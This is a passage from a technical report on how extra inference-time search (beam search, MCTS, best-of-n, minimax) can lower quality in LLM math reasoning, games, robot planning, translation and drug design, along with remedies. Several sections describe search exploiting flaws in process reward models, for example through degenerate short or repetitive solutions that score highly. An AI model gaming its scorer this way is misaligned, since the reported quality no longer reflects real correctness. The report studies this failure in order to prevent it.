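Looking deeper may still help, because learned scorers tend to be more accurate on nearly finished solutions. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between a PRM's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. They attribute the difference to the PRM's training, but even perfect scores for early steps would predict the final answer less well, because the model can still make a mistake later.

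### Losing correct solutions before they are finished

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with *repeated sampling*, in which the model writes complete solutions independently. It tested two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH, guided the search with both kinds of scorer, and measured the coverage of each method's finished solutions.

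Beam search did better than repeated sampling when each method produced a single solution, by more than 20 points with the PRM on GSM8K. As the number of solutions grew, repeated sampling overtook it. At 32 solutions, beam search trailed on GSM8K by about 5 points with the PRM and about 10 with the outcome value model. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points with the PRM and about 20 with the outcome value model.

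The same researchers give exact figures for Mistral on GSM8K in a follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025):

| Finished solutions | Coverage, repeated sampling | Coverage, beam search with an outcome value model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% |

Beam search's coverage still rises with more solutions here, so in this report's terms the result looks like a ceiling. It isn't a decline.

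Coverage measures whether the batch contains any correct solution, so a bad choice of final answer can't explain the difference. In beam search, the scorer's mistakes can leave the batch with no correct solution, and then even a perfect verifier at the end couldn't recover one.

The comparison also favors beam search. Yu, Li and Wang compared the two methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, but their beam search generated eight candidates per step for every solution it kept. A search that finished 32 solutions therefore generated 256 candidates at each step, enough text for far more than 32 independent attempts. But with only one solution, coverage equals accuracy, so beam search's early lead is a real gain for a system that has to give a single answer.

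Even a small loss at each step puts a ceiling on how often the search can succeed. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each selection has a 98% chance of keeping at least one partial solution that can still succeed. If the selections are independent, the chance that one remains after ten steps is only 82%. Repeated sampling makes no such selections, so its coverage can keep rising on any problem that the model sometimes solves.

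Yu, Li and Wang traced where the searches with outcome value models went wrong, using b = 8 and K = 64. They called a partial solution valid if the generator could complete it correctly in at least one of four attempts on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH. Between 77% and 89% of failed searches had discarded every valid candidate at some step. In the rest, the generator had failed to write a valid candidate.

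The labels are noisy, especially on GSM8K. If eight partial solutions each have a 3% chance of leading to the right answer, there is a 38% chance that all 32 attempts to complete them will fail and the method will wrongly label all eight invalid. This probably inflates the share of failures attributed to selection somewhat, but the effect would have to be very large for generation to be the main cause.

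When the researchers raised the number of candidates (K) but kept the number of places (b) at 8, coverage failed to improve and sometimes fell. They also tested the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the scorers' success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. This is the same pattern as in best-of-n, except that it happens at every step of the solution.

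Yu, Li and Wang found evidence against the scorers by drawing candidates at random, with only a slight preference for high scores, and counting how often a valid one survived. Random selection beat selecting by the outcome value model's scores by 1.6 points on GSM8K and by 11.2 points on MATH problems from a difficulty level missing from the training data. This may be because the top eight candidates often share the same mistake, while a random eight are more varied. The test covered only single selections, so it doesn't show that a search that ignored its scorer would solve more problems.

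### Does difficulty make the problem worse?

MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. With DeepSeekMath as the generator, beam search's lead over repeated sampling, in points of coverage, was:

| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
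| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, beam search generally lost more on harder problems, and leaving a level out of training increased the loss further. The PRM did worse than the outcome value model throughout at 32 solutions. Yu, Li and Wang suspect the cause is its training data, a public set in which some steps had no labels. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* that PRMs give unreliable scores to reasoning unlike their training data.

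An earlier, widely cited study seems to have found the opposite. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran beam search and best-of-n on 500 MATH problems with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model from 2023. They first trained a PRM on the human step labels released by Lightman and colleagues, but even best-of-n exploited it easily, probably because GPT-4 had written the labeled solutions. They then trained a second PRM by completing PaLM's own partial solutions many times and recording how often the final answer was right.

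Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. When the problems were divided into fifths by how often PaLM solved them, beam search became less accurate on the two easiest fifths as its budget rose from 4 to 256 candidates, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-n on the next two fifths, and neither method made much progress on the hardest.

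Some of beam search's solutions show how it exploited the PRM. A few ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy questions the PRM is mostly right, so stronger search mainly amplifies its remaining quirks. On harder questions the model rarely produces a correct solution unaided, and even imperfect guidance makes one more likely.

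The two studies measured different things, which probably accounts for most of the disagreement. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of one final answer. For both methods, they added up the PRM's scores for all solutions with the same answer and returned the answer with the highest total. A single correct solution in a large batch counts fully towards coverage, but it rarely wins a weighted vote.

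Suppose a generator solves a hard problem 5% of the time. Repeated sampling with 32 solutions then has 81% coverage, but on average fewer than two of the 32 are correct. Suppose also that beam search loses every valid path half the time and otherwise finishes with 16 correct solutions out of 32. Its coverage is 50%, but the correct answer has a good chance of winning the vote whenever it survives. Beam search could therefore have much lower coverage than repeated sampling but higher accuracy.

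On easy problems, the order can reverse, with beam search doing worse than independent sampling. Independent solutions are mostly correct, so a vote among them usually gives the right answer. If beam search finds a high-scoring mistake, it can fill its batch with variations on that mistake and leave few correct solutions to outvote them. This barely affects coverage as long as one correct solution survives.

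The studies also defined difficulty and budget differently. Snell and colleagues grouped problems by the generator's success rate, which predicted the effect of search better than MATH's official levels did. They counted the candidates written at each step, so a search that Yu, Li and Wang would list under 32 solutions would have a budget of 256 by Snell and colleagues' count. At small budgets the two sets of results agree fairly well, since beam search's lead at one solution was largest at the middle difficulty levels. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also reports that the best search method depends on the generator, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem.

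Snell and colleagues also tried looking ahead. Before scoring a step, their *lookahead search* had the model write up to three more steps, then used the PRM's score at the end of that continuation. In Go, looking further ahead exposes bad moves. Here it generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. The researchers say that the extra steps used up compute and that a more powerful search exploits the PRM more. With three extra steps, each candidate takes four times as much compute, so a budget of 256 covers only 64 candidates. The results don't separate the effect of having fewer candidates from the effect of exploitation.

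Yu, Li and Wang kept the number of candidates fixed and found a modest benefit from looking ahead. They completed each partial solution once and scored the finished version with the outcome value model. This kept a valid path 1.7 to 6 percentage points more often than scoring the partial solution directly. The same model produced both scores, but finished solutions were easier to score.

### An AlphaZero-style search that got worse

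Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, ran an AlphaZero-style MCTS on GSM8K with a small, older language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and a value network that they trained on its solutions. Accuracy levelled off and then fell as the search used more tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes). With a modified search, which they call ReSCALE, it kept rising:

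| Tokens used | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

Best-of-32, using the same value network to select the answer, was 53.4% accurate and used 3,500 tokens. The largest AlphaZero-style searches used about five times as many tokens for almost the same accuracy.

Both tree searches had the same language model and value network. They differed in how they spent visits. The AlphaZero-style version used the PUCT formula, with some random noise, and favoured the step with the most visits. ReSCALE chooses a step as follows:

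1. It adds a random number, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each candidate step's probability, and keeps the highest totals. This is a way of drawing several different steps at random while respecting the model's preferences.
2. It divides its visits equally among the remaining steps, then eliminates the worse half according to a score that includes their values so far. It repeats this *sequential halving* until one step is left.

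With eight candidate steps and 24 visits, each step gets one visit in the first round. The best four then get two more each, and the best two of those get four more each. Deeper in the tree, ReSCALE uses a different rule that combines the model's probabilities with the estimated values. It estimates the value of an unvisited step partly from the average value of its visited neighbours.

The researchers found that in searches that ended in wrong answers, the AlphaZero-style version had spent most of its visits on a few steps, and more unevenly as the budget grew. In Go, the same concentration helps to expose blunders. But if a learned model also scores the finished solutions, extra visits beneath an overrated step may never produce a score that corrects the overestimate. Sequential halving guarantees that each competing step gets a fair number of visits before the search drops it.

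With 50 visits per decision, ReSCALE was 60.1% accurate. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points without sequential halving and by 1.7 without the Gumbel noise. The evaluator was the same throughout, so at least part of the decline came from the rule for allocating visits. But the new rule can't correct a consistent error in the evaluator. If a wrong step gets a higher value than the alternatives in every round, sequential halving still selects it.

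ReSCALE's continued improvement is less certain than the AlphaZero-style version's decline. ReSCALE's average accuracy rose by only half a point between the medium and large budgets, about half of the standard deviation across settings. The accuracy of its best setting fell from 60.2% to 59.7%. The larger budgets allowed more candidate steps and deeper trees as well as more visits, so the AlphaZero-style version's decline may not be due to the visits alone.

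It's also unclear what reward the searches received for a finished solution. Ugadiarov and colleagues describe passing a reward up the tree, which may come from fixed rules or a trained model, but don't say which they used in these tests. If the reward reflected whether the solution was actually correct, the searches were closer to Go than the usual reasoning search is, and the rule for allocating visits would be an even more likely cause of the decline.

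The second task was Game24, in which the system uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. As the search budget grew, the AlphaZero-style search scored 74.4%, 84.3% and then 82.9%, while ReSCALE scored 71.6%, 83.4% and 85.3%. Both were far ahead of best-of-32, which scored 54.1%, at all three budgets, including the largest, where the AlphaZero-style search had declined.

### Other recent budget curves

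Curves for step-by-step search tend to cover a small range of search sizes, because each point takes a lot of computation. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested three generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including medicine and logic. A beam of width k generated k² candidates at each step. The tests stopped at a width of four, where one subject took about a week on one high-end processor.

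They compared a PRM with *perplexity*, a measure of how predictable the generator finds its own text:

| Generator | Width 1, perplexity | Width 4, perplexity | Width 1, PRM | Width 4, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The PRM was trained on mathematics, yet it helped on average across all ten subjects. The declines under perplexity are less certain than they look, because the standard errors are about three points at width four.

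Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

Δ is the difference in true quality between a correct and an incorrect candidate, and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. The formula assumes these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and it compares one correct candidate with n − 1 incorrect ones. On average, the highest score among the incorrect candidates exceeds their true quality by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), and the limit is the n at which this excess equals Δ. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the limit is about 16 candidates, or a beam width of four. If Δ equals σ, the limit is below three, and no beam is worth using.

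But accuracy doesn't peak at this limit. Suppose half of all candidates are correct and Δ equals σ. The formula's limit is then below three candidates, yet choosing the highest score is right 50% of the time with one candidate, 63% with two and 86% with 16. As in best-of-n, independent bell-curve errors can't make accuracy fall as the pool grows. If the falls under perplexity are real, something else must cause them, such as a systematic preference for certain wrong steps. Perplexity is likely to have this preference because a fluent or repetitive mistake can be highly predictable.

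*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found a similar result with larger models. It tested eight open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam grew, and for some reasoning models it dropped sharply beyond a beam size of two. The beam search kept the most probable text and used no trained verifier, so the result is further evidence against using the generator's own confidence to guide search, but little evidence about PRMs.

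Cinquin and colleagues used a recent PRM, with a matching Qwen generator, on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the two versions of beam search 71.8% and 71.9%, and MCTS 71.2%. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of eight independent solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the PRM failed to select some correct solutions the generator had already produced. A search that kept only the best candidate at each step did no better with 20 candidates (71.2%) than with 6 (71.6%).

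The clearest exception is a search whose steps bring in outside information. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a tree search for questions that require combining facts from several sources. Its steps include tool calls such as web search, and the language model itself scores how much each result has added. They report that the search beat parallel sampling at all three budget levels on four benchmarks, and that at its smallest budget it beat parallel sampling with four times as much. A web page can contradict an earlier step in a way that more text from the same model may not, though it isn't a final result like the end of a Go game.

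## Does extra search also backfire in planning, translation and design?

Extra search also backfires in planning, translation and design, but evaluator errors are only one of the reasons. Researchers first noticed the effect more than forty years ago in artificial board games, where it is easiest to analyse because they know which positions are really won.

### Deeper search in artificial games

Before MCTS, most game programs used *minimax*, which looks a fixed number of turns ahead, scores the positions there, and works backwards, assuming each player picks their best move. Minimax keeps only one of the scores beneath a move, whereas MCTS averages them. In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found games in which deeper minimax search chose worse moves, an effect known as game-tree pathology.

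Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, measured this effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for other research. The board starts as a grid of random 1s and 0s. Players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half until a single square is left. The player who moves last wins if that square is a 1. The evaluator is a count of the remaining 1s, not a learned function, and a higher count is better for that player.

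Nau calculated how often minimax picks the right move, 15 moves from the end, when one of the two options wins and the other loses:

| Search depth in plies | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% |
| 5 | 56.3% |
| 10 | 53.8% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 14 | 100% |

At 13 plies, the search does no better than chance. At 14, each line ends with two squares, and the count then determines the winner.

The evaluator gets more accurate near the end of the game, so deeper searches use better scores. With four moves left, a one-ply search already chooses correctly 90% of the time. Minimax loses more accuracy by combining the scores than it gains from using better ones.

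### How the errors grow over two levels

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) gives a small example. An evaluator labels each position a win or a loss for us, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. We can play B or C, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluator labels both positions after B as wins, but only one of the two after C.

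Minimax concludes that B wins, that C loses (because the opponent will pick the losing reply), and that our position is therefore won. The chance of error builds up as follows:

1. The label for B is wrong if either of the two wins beneath it is really a loss. The chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.
2. The label for C is wrong if the supposed loss is really a win and the other position is a win as labelled. The chance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.
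3. The label for our position is wrong if B really loses and C loses too. The chance is 0.19 × 0.91, or 17.29%.

Scoring our position directly, without search, would be wrong only 10% of the time.

Search doesn't always increase the error. If the evaluator had labelled both positions after C as wins too, our position would be lost only if both moves were mislabelled, which has a probability of 0.19², or 3.6%. Search increases the error in positions where every move looks lost for the player to move, because a single wrong label means the evaluator has missed a winning move. Any game that either side can win contains lost positions of this kind, so Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game is pathological in some positions.

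KataGo averages scores, so independent errors tend to cancel out. Minimax instead keeps extreme scores, as best-of-n does, so a single error can decide the result. If the two labels beneath B were always right or wrong together, B's error rate would stay at 10% instead of rising to 19%.

### Why real games mostly escape

The two halves of a board in Pearl's game are unrelated, whereas a strong position in chess usually leads to other strong positions. Nau tested whether this difference matters by changing only how the board is filled. He gave each move in the game tree a random value of +1 or −1, and put a 1 in a final square if the values of the moves leading to it added up to more than zero, so neighbouring positions had similar prospects. In simulations with 14 moves left and the same evaluator, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% when searching one ply ahead to 98.1% when searching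 12.

Errors that neighbouring positions share can also be harmless. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study of king-and-rook against king chess endgames in which deeper search made the scores less accurate but improved the moves. The evaluator misjudged all the positions at a given depth by a similar amount, which preserved their order, and minimax uses only that order to choose a move.

Deeper search can also backfire in board games, puzzles and route-finding. According to Zuckerman and colleagues' review, *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found local pathology, where searching deeper from a particular position leads to worse decisions, in 5.5–9.2% of the chess endgame positions tested, although deeper search helped overall. In Kalah, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, deeper search consistently did harm when players had enough moves to choose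 from. Even in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent, 19.7% of positions were pathological. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes the effect as a practical problem in route-finding.

### When more visits mislead MCTS

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) found the same effect in MCTS in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, which later appeared at the planning conference ICAPS. They used an early form of MCTS with no policy network, which follows the move with the highest Q + c√(log N/n). The letters mean the same as in KataGo's formula, and c again sets how much the search explores.

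Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of games with an adjustable *critical rate*, γ. In a position that the player to move can win, one move always keeps the win, and every other move loses it with probability γ. The evaluator's scores came from the distributions of scores that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions. For each setting, they generated 500 games, each 50 plies deep, and raised the search budget from 10 to 100,000 visits.

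When γ was 1, accuracy fell at larger search budgets regardless of the exploration constant, the number of moves or the source of the scores. When γ was 0.9, it fell mainly when each position had many moves and the search explored heavily. When γ was 0.5, the drop almost disappeared.

With enough exploration, it occurred even when the evaluator gave the true value of every position. A game with two moves per position and a γ of 1 shows how this can happen. The formulas in the paper give the share of positions that are won for us at each depth after a winning move and after a losing one:

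| Plies after our move | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% | 1.6 |

If the search spreads its visits evenly, the deepest positions dominate each average because there are so many of them. The averages for the two moves become almost equal, so small irregularities in which positions the search visits can determine which move it chooses. With b moves per position, each ply multiplies the difference between the averages by 1 − γ(1 − 1/b). With two moves per position and a γ of 0.5, almost 18 points of the difference remain after six plies, so the good move is much easier to recognise.

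Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that the effect occurs when γ is 1 and c is at least √(N³/(2 log N)), where N is now the total budget. For 10,000 visits, that threshold is about 233,000, while c is usually near 1. In their experiments, they found pathology at much lower values of c than the proof requires, but heavy exploration still made it worse. The AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K had the opposite problem because it concentrated its visits on a few steps, which can also waste a larger budget.

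It's unclear how much of this carries over to real games. In each sample of about 20,000 chess positions, 40–50% of positions had a critical rate above 0.9, as estimated by deep Stockfish searches. Later in the game, most positions had rates close to either 0 or 1. But Nguyen and Ramanujan didn't test whether MCTS gets worse with more visits in chess or any other real game. MCTS also showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's game.

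### Planning with a learned model

In chess and Go, the program can compute the result of each move from the rules. A robot often also has to learn a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Researchers have usually blamed planning failures on these models, because small prediction errors build up over a long plan.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute more of the problem to the value function. They compared two programs that learn to control simulated robots. TD-MPC2 normally searches before each action, while MR.Q normally takes the action its policy network proposes, without searching. They removed the search from TD-MPC2 and added the same search to MR.Q.

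That search draws 512 candidate sequences of three actions, including 24 from the policy network. It scores each sequence by adding the model's predicted rewards for the three steps to the value function's estimate of the rewards after them. It then draws new candidates near the best 64 and repeats, for six rounds in all. The robot carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence before the program searches again.

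Search lowered MR.Q's scores on all 12 tasks tested from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark, and raised TD-MPC2's on 11 of them, even though the two programs' predictions were about equally accurate. In a task where a simulated dog has to run, MR.Q's error in predicting the value of its plans was 1.14 and TD-MPC2's was 5.33, but search lowered MR.Q's score by 208 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 23. These errors were measured on states and actions along the trained programs' own paths, so errors could be larger on the candidates that the search considered and rejected.

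The experiment switches search on or off instead of increasing it gradually, so it can't show whether performance would peak at some smaller budget.

### Search that spoils its own evaluator

The value function learns from the actions the program takes, and search changes those actions. During training, the target for an action's value is the reward it brought plus the estimated value of the action the policy network would take next. Without search, the program then takes actions close to the policy network's choice. If the value function overrates them, worse results than it predicted soon correct it.

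With search, the program often takes a different action from the one its policy network would choose. The training targets still use the policy network's choice, but the program has less experience of how that choice turns out, so an inflated estimate can go uncorrected. That estimate then raises the targets for earlier states and the scores of plans that lead to the overestimated state. Chang and colleagues checked the estimates by returning the simulator to recorded states and running it forward 100 times from each one. Adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task they examined. Search raised MR.Q's score only on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where the overestimation was smallest.

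In the first version of their abstract, Chang and colleagues named the main problem as *distribution shift*, the mismatch between the actions in the training data and those the value function has to judge. In the latest version, they name overestimation instead. The two explanations are compatible, since the mismatch causes the overestimation, but the later wording better fits their remedy, which lowers the inflated values and leaves the mismatch in place.

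The remedy, called MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in the training targets and when scoring plans. Suppose the ten estimates for a familiar action lie between 9.8 and 10.2, and those for an unfamiliar action lie between 6 and 15, with an average of 10.5. The unfamiliar action ranks higher by average, but the familiar one ranks higher by minimum, 9.8 to 6. However, the program also undervalues unfamiliar actions that are good. The minimum also doesn't help if all ten functions overrate an action by a similar amount.

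These are the average scores on four benchmarks, each on its own scale:

| Benchmark | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Plain search helped on the hardest robots, the humanoids with hands, so it isn't always harmful, even with inflated values. On the DeepMind Control Suite, the repaired search still did slightly worse than no search. MRS.Q also took 53 hours to train on one task, compared with 10 for MR.Q.

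MRS.Q changes a few other settings, but the number of value functions matters most. Going back from ten to two lowered the score by 0.63 points on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. Twenty worked about as well as ten. Scoring plans by the average of the ten, while keeping the minimum in the training targets, lowered the scores by 0.33 and 0.19. So the harm seems to arise partly when the search picks a plan, as in best-of-n, and partly when the value function learns.

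Chang and colleagues also describe a case in which search fails even with a perfect model and a perfect value function. At each step, only one of ten actions leads forward, and the rest lead to dead ends. A thousand random sequences of three actions have a 63% chance of including the right one. If the sequences are ten actions long, the chance falls to about one in ten million. The failure comes from looking further ahead without drawing enough sequences to cover the possibilities, not from errors in the scores. Following the value function one step at a time would succeed.

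Staying near familiar actions avoids some of these errors but limits what search can gain. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports this trade-off in MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with MCTS. The model evaluates unfamiliar ways of playing inaccurately, which limits how far planning can improve on the policy network. The policy network reduces the problem by steering the search towards actions the model predicts well.

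### Wider beams and empty translations

Machine translation had a well-known version of the problem before large language models became widely used in the field. A translation system generates a sentence one word at a time and scores it by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each word. This estimate of the whole sentence's probability is the evaluator. The search budget is the beam width, which is the number of partial translations the system keeps at each step.

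Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam width for eight language pairs. Quality, measured by overlap with human translations, peaked at widths between 4 and about 30 and then declined, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the model's most probable translation of each sentence in an English–German test set, and more than half of these translations were empty.

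Much of this happens because the system multiplies word probabilities to score a sentence, which penalizes length. Suppose a good translation has 20 words and the system gives each a probability of 0.8. The whole sentence then has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If the system gives a 2% probability to stopping before the first word, the empty translation scores higher. A narrow beam rarely finds it, because stopping immediately is much less probable than the best first words. A wide beam keeps it as a candidate until the probabilities of the longer sentences have fallen below 2%.

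Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the most probable translation is the wrong thing to search for, because the most probable single output can be quite unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it. A translation system can therefore represent the range of good translations fairly well and still give its highest probability to a bad one. This problem differs from random error in a verifier because it can arise even when the probabilities are quite accurate.

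One alternative is to draw many translations and choose the one most similar, on average, to the others. Later systems measured similarity with learned quality metrics, which introduced a new error that search could exploit. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found that such metrics scored the chosen translations too high relative to human ratings, even when the metrics had not been used to choose them. People rated translations chosen with several metrics together higher than those chosen with one.

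### Molecules that only one model likes

In drug design, a program may change a molecule step by step to raise a learned model's estimate of how likely the molecule is to act on a particular protein. The search budget is the number of steps. Testing each molecule in a laboratory is slow and expensive, so researchers often check the result with other models.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, split the known data for each protein in half. They trained one model on the first half and optimised molecules to raise its score. They also trained two control models, one on the same half with a different random seed and the other on the second half. During optimisation, the first model's score kept rising and the controls' scores lagged behind. Part of the first model's increase came from exploiting quirks of that model and its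 training data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, attributed the failures to the predictive models, not the optimisation. The models already disagreed about ordinary molecules in the data, so molecules chosen for their high scores on one model would be expected to score lower on the others. This is the winner's curse again, and it can occur even if the search finds no molecules unlike those the model has seen. With better predictive models, the optimised molecules also scored highly on the control models.

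Both studies used predictions in place of laboratory results. A control model can share the first model's mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a molecule works. A control score that lags behind the first model's score also doesn't show that the molecules got worse.

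## Which changes stop extra search from doing harm?

Extra search stops doing harm if the system limits how strongly it favours the highest scores, or if it gets better information about which answers are right. A limit usually makes quality level off, while better information can let it keep rising.

These changes also provide evidence about causes. If quality falls under one selection rule but holds steady under another, with the same generator and evaluator, the first rule contributed to the fall. For example, ReSCALE removed a decline on GSM8K by spreading visits more evenly. However, a change can prevent a fall without removing its cause. With a smaller n, the evaluator still makes the same errors, but the search finds fewer of them.

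### Choosing at random from the top answers

Best-of-n can return an answer up to n times as often as the generator writes it, so a rare error can become the usual answer as n grows. To limit this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n answers, keeping the highest-scoring 1/M of them, and returning one of those at random. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, the system picks at random from the top 100. No answer can then be more than M times as likely as it was under the generator, however large n is.

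Take the earlier example in which 20% of answers are correct and another 0.2% are wrong but outscore everything else. With M = 10, the results are:

| Answers drawn (n) | Accuracy, plain best-of-n | Accuracy, random choice from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 95% | 91% |
| 400 | 45% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 98% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | 98% |

The rare wrong answers make up 0.2% of the generator's output, so they can make up at most 2% of what the system returns. At n = 21 the new rule does slightly worse, because it picks from the top three and some batches contain fewer than three correct answers.

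The choice of M matters as much as the choice of n did before. In the same example with a large n, accuracy is only 40% with M = 2, because most of the top half is wrong, but 80% with M = 100.

Sriraman and Block prove that the shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times:

E(M) + M × δ + 1/n

As before, δ is the reward model's pairwise error, and E(M) is the part of the better way's probability that exceeds M times the generator's. The only term that contains n shrinks as n grows. They didn't test the rule on any model, and they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a fall at large n isn't a concern. They also say their rule may be "too conservative in practice", because it relies on general guarantees and doesn't use what a model has learned about the answers themselves.

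### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues limit selection using the sizes of the scores, not only their order. Their method works like this:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over all the answers equals 1. The setting β controls how cautious the method is.
3. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β). Go through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could have.
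4. Return the first accepted answer. If the method accepts none, return one more answer from the generator without scoring it.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, so the system never accepts an answer that scores lower. An answer with a perfect score has a weight of 10, so even the highest-scoring answer is only ten times as likely as it is under the generator. The method is called pessimistic because it assumes a high score on a rare answer may be a mistake.

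Once n is somewhat larger than R/β, the regret is at most a constant times:

√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β

R, C and ε have the same meanings as in the guarantee for plain best-of-n. That guarantee contained a term that grew with n, but this one doesn't contain n. Quality can still fall with more samples if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't drop below that level. The best β is ε/√C, which makes the regret proportional to ε, the best rate that any method can guarantee. Developers rarely know C or ε, so they usually have to tune β.

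Huang and colleagues tested the method on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with four reward models and n = 8,192. The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the generator's own accuracy:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
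| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With OASST on GSM8K, pessimistic selection turned a loss into a roughly break-even result. Elsewhere the differences are mostly small, and many aren't statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues set its β to the best value but left n at 8,192 for plain best-of-n. They suspect the gains are small because well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

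Replacing the reward model had a much larger effect than changing the selection rule. On GSM8K, switching from OASST to ArmoRM moved plain best-of-n from −5.6% to +13.1%, a gain almost three times as large as the one from pessimistic selection with OASST. The four reward models differ in both size and training, so we can't tell from this test which difference was responsible. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because Llama-RM did much better than ArmoRM on MATH with fewer than half as many parameters.

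A better evaluator may still be exploitable in other ways. In Go, new adversaries beat versions of KataGo that had trained on earlier attacks.

### Tuning the strength of selection

If developers can measure true quality for a sample of answers, they can estimate where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes answers with both a reward-model score and a true score, and converts the reward-model scores into ranks. It then uses the peak equation given earlier to find the n at which the estimated slope of the quality curve is zero. The method needs the true scores only once, so they can come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every answer.

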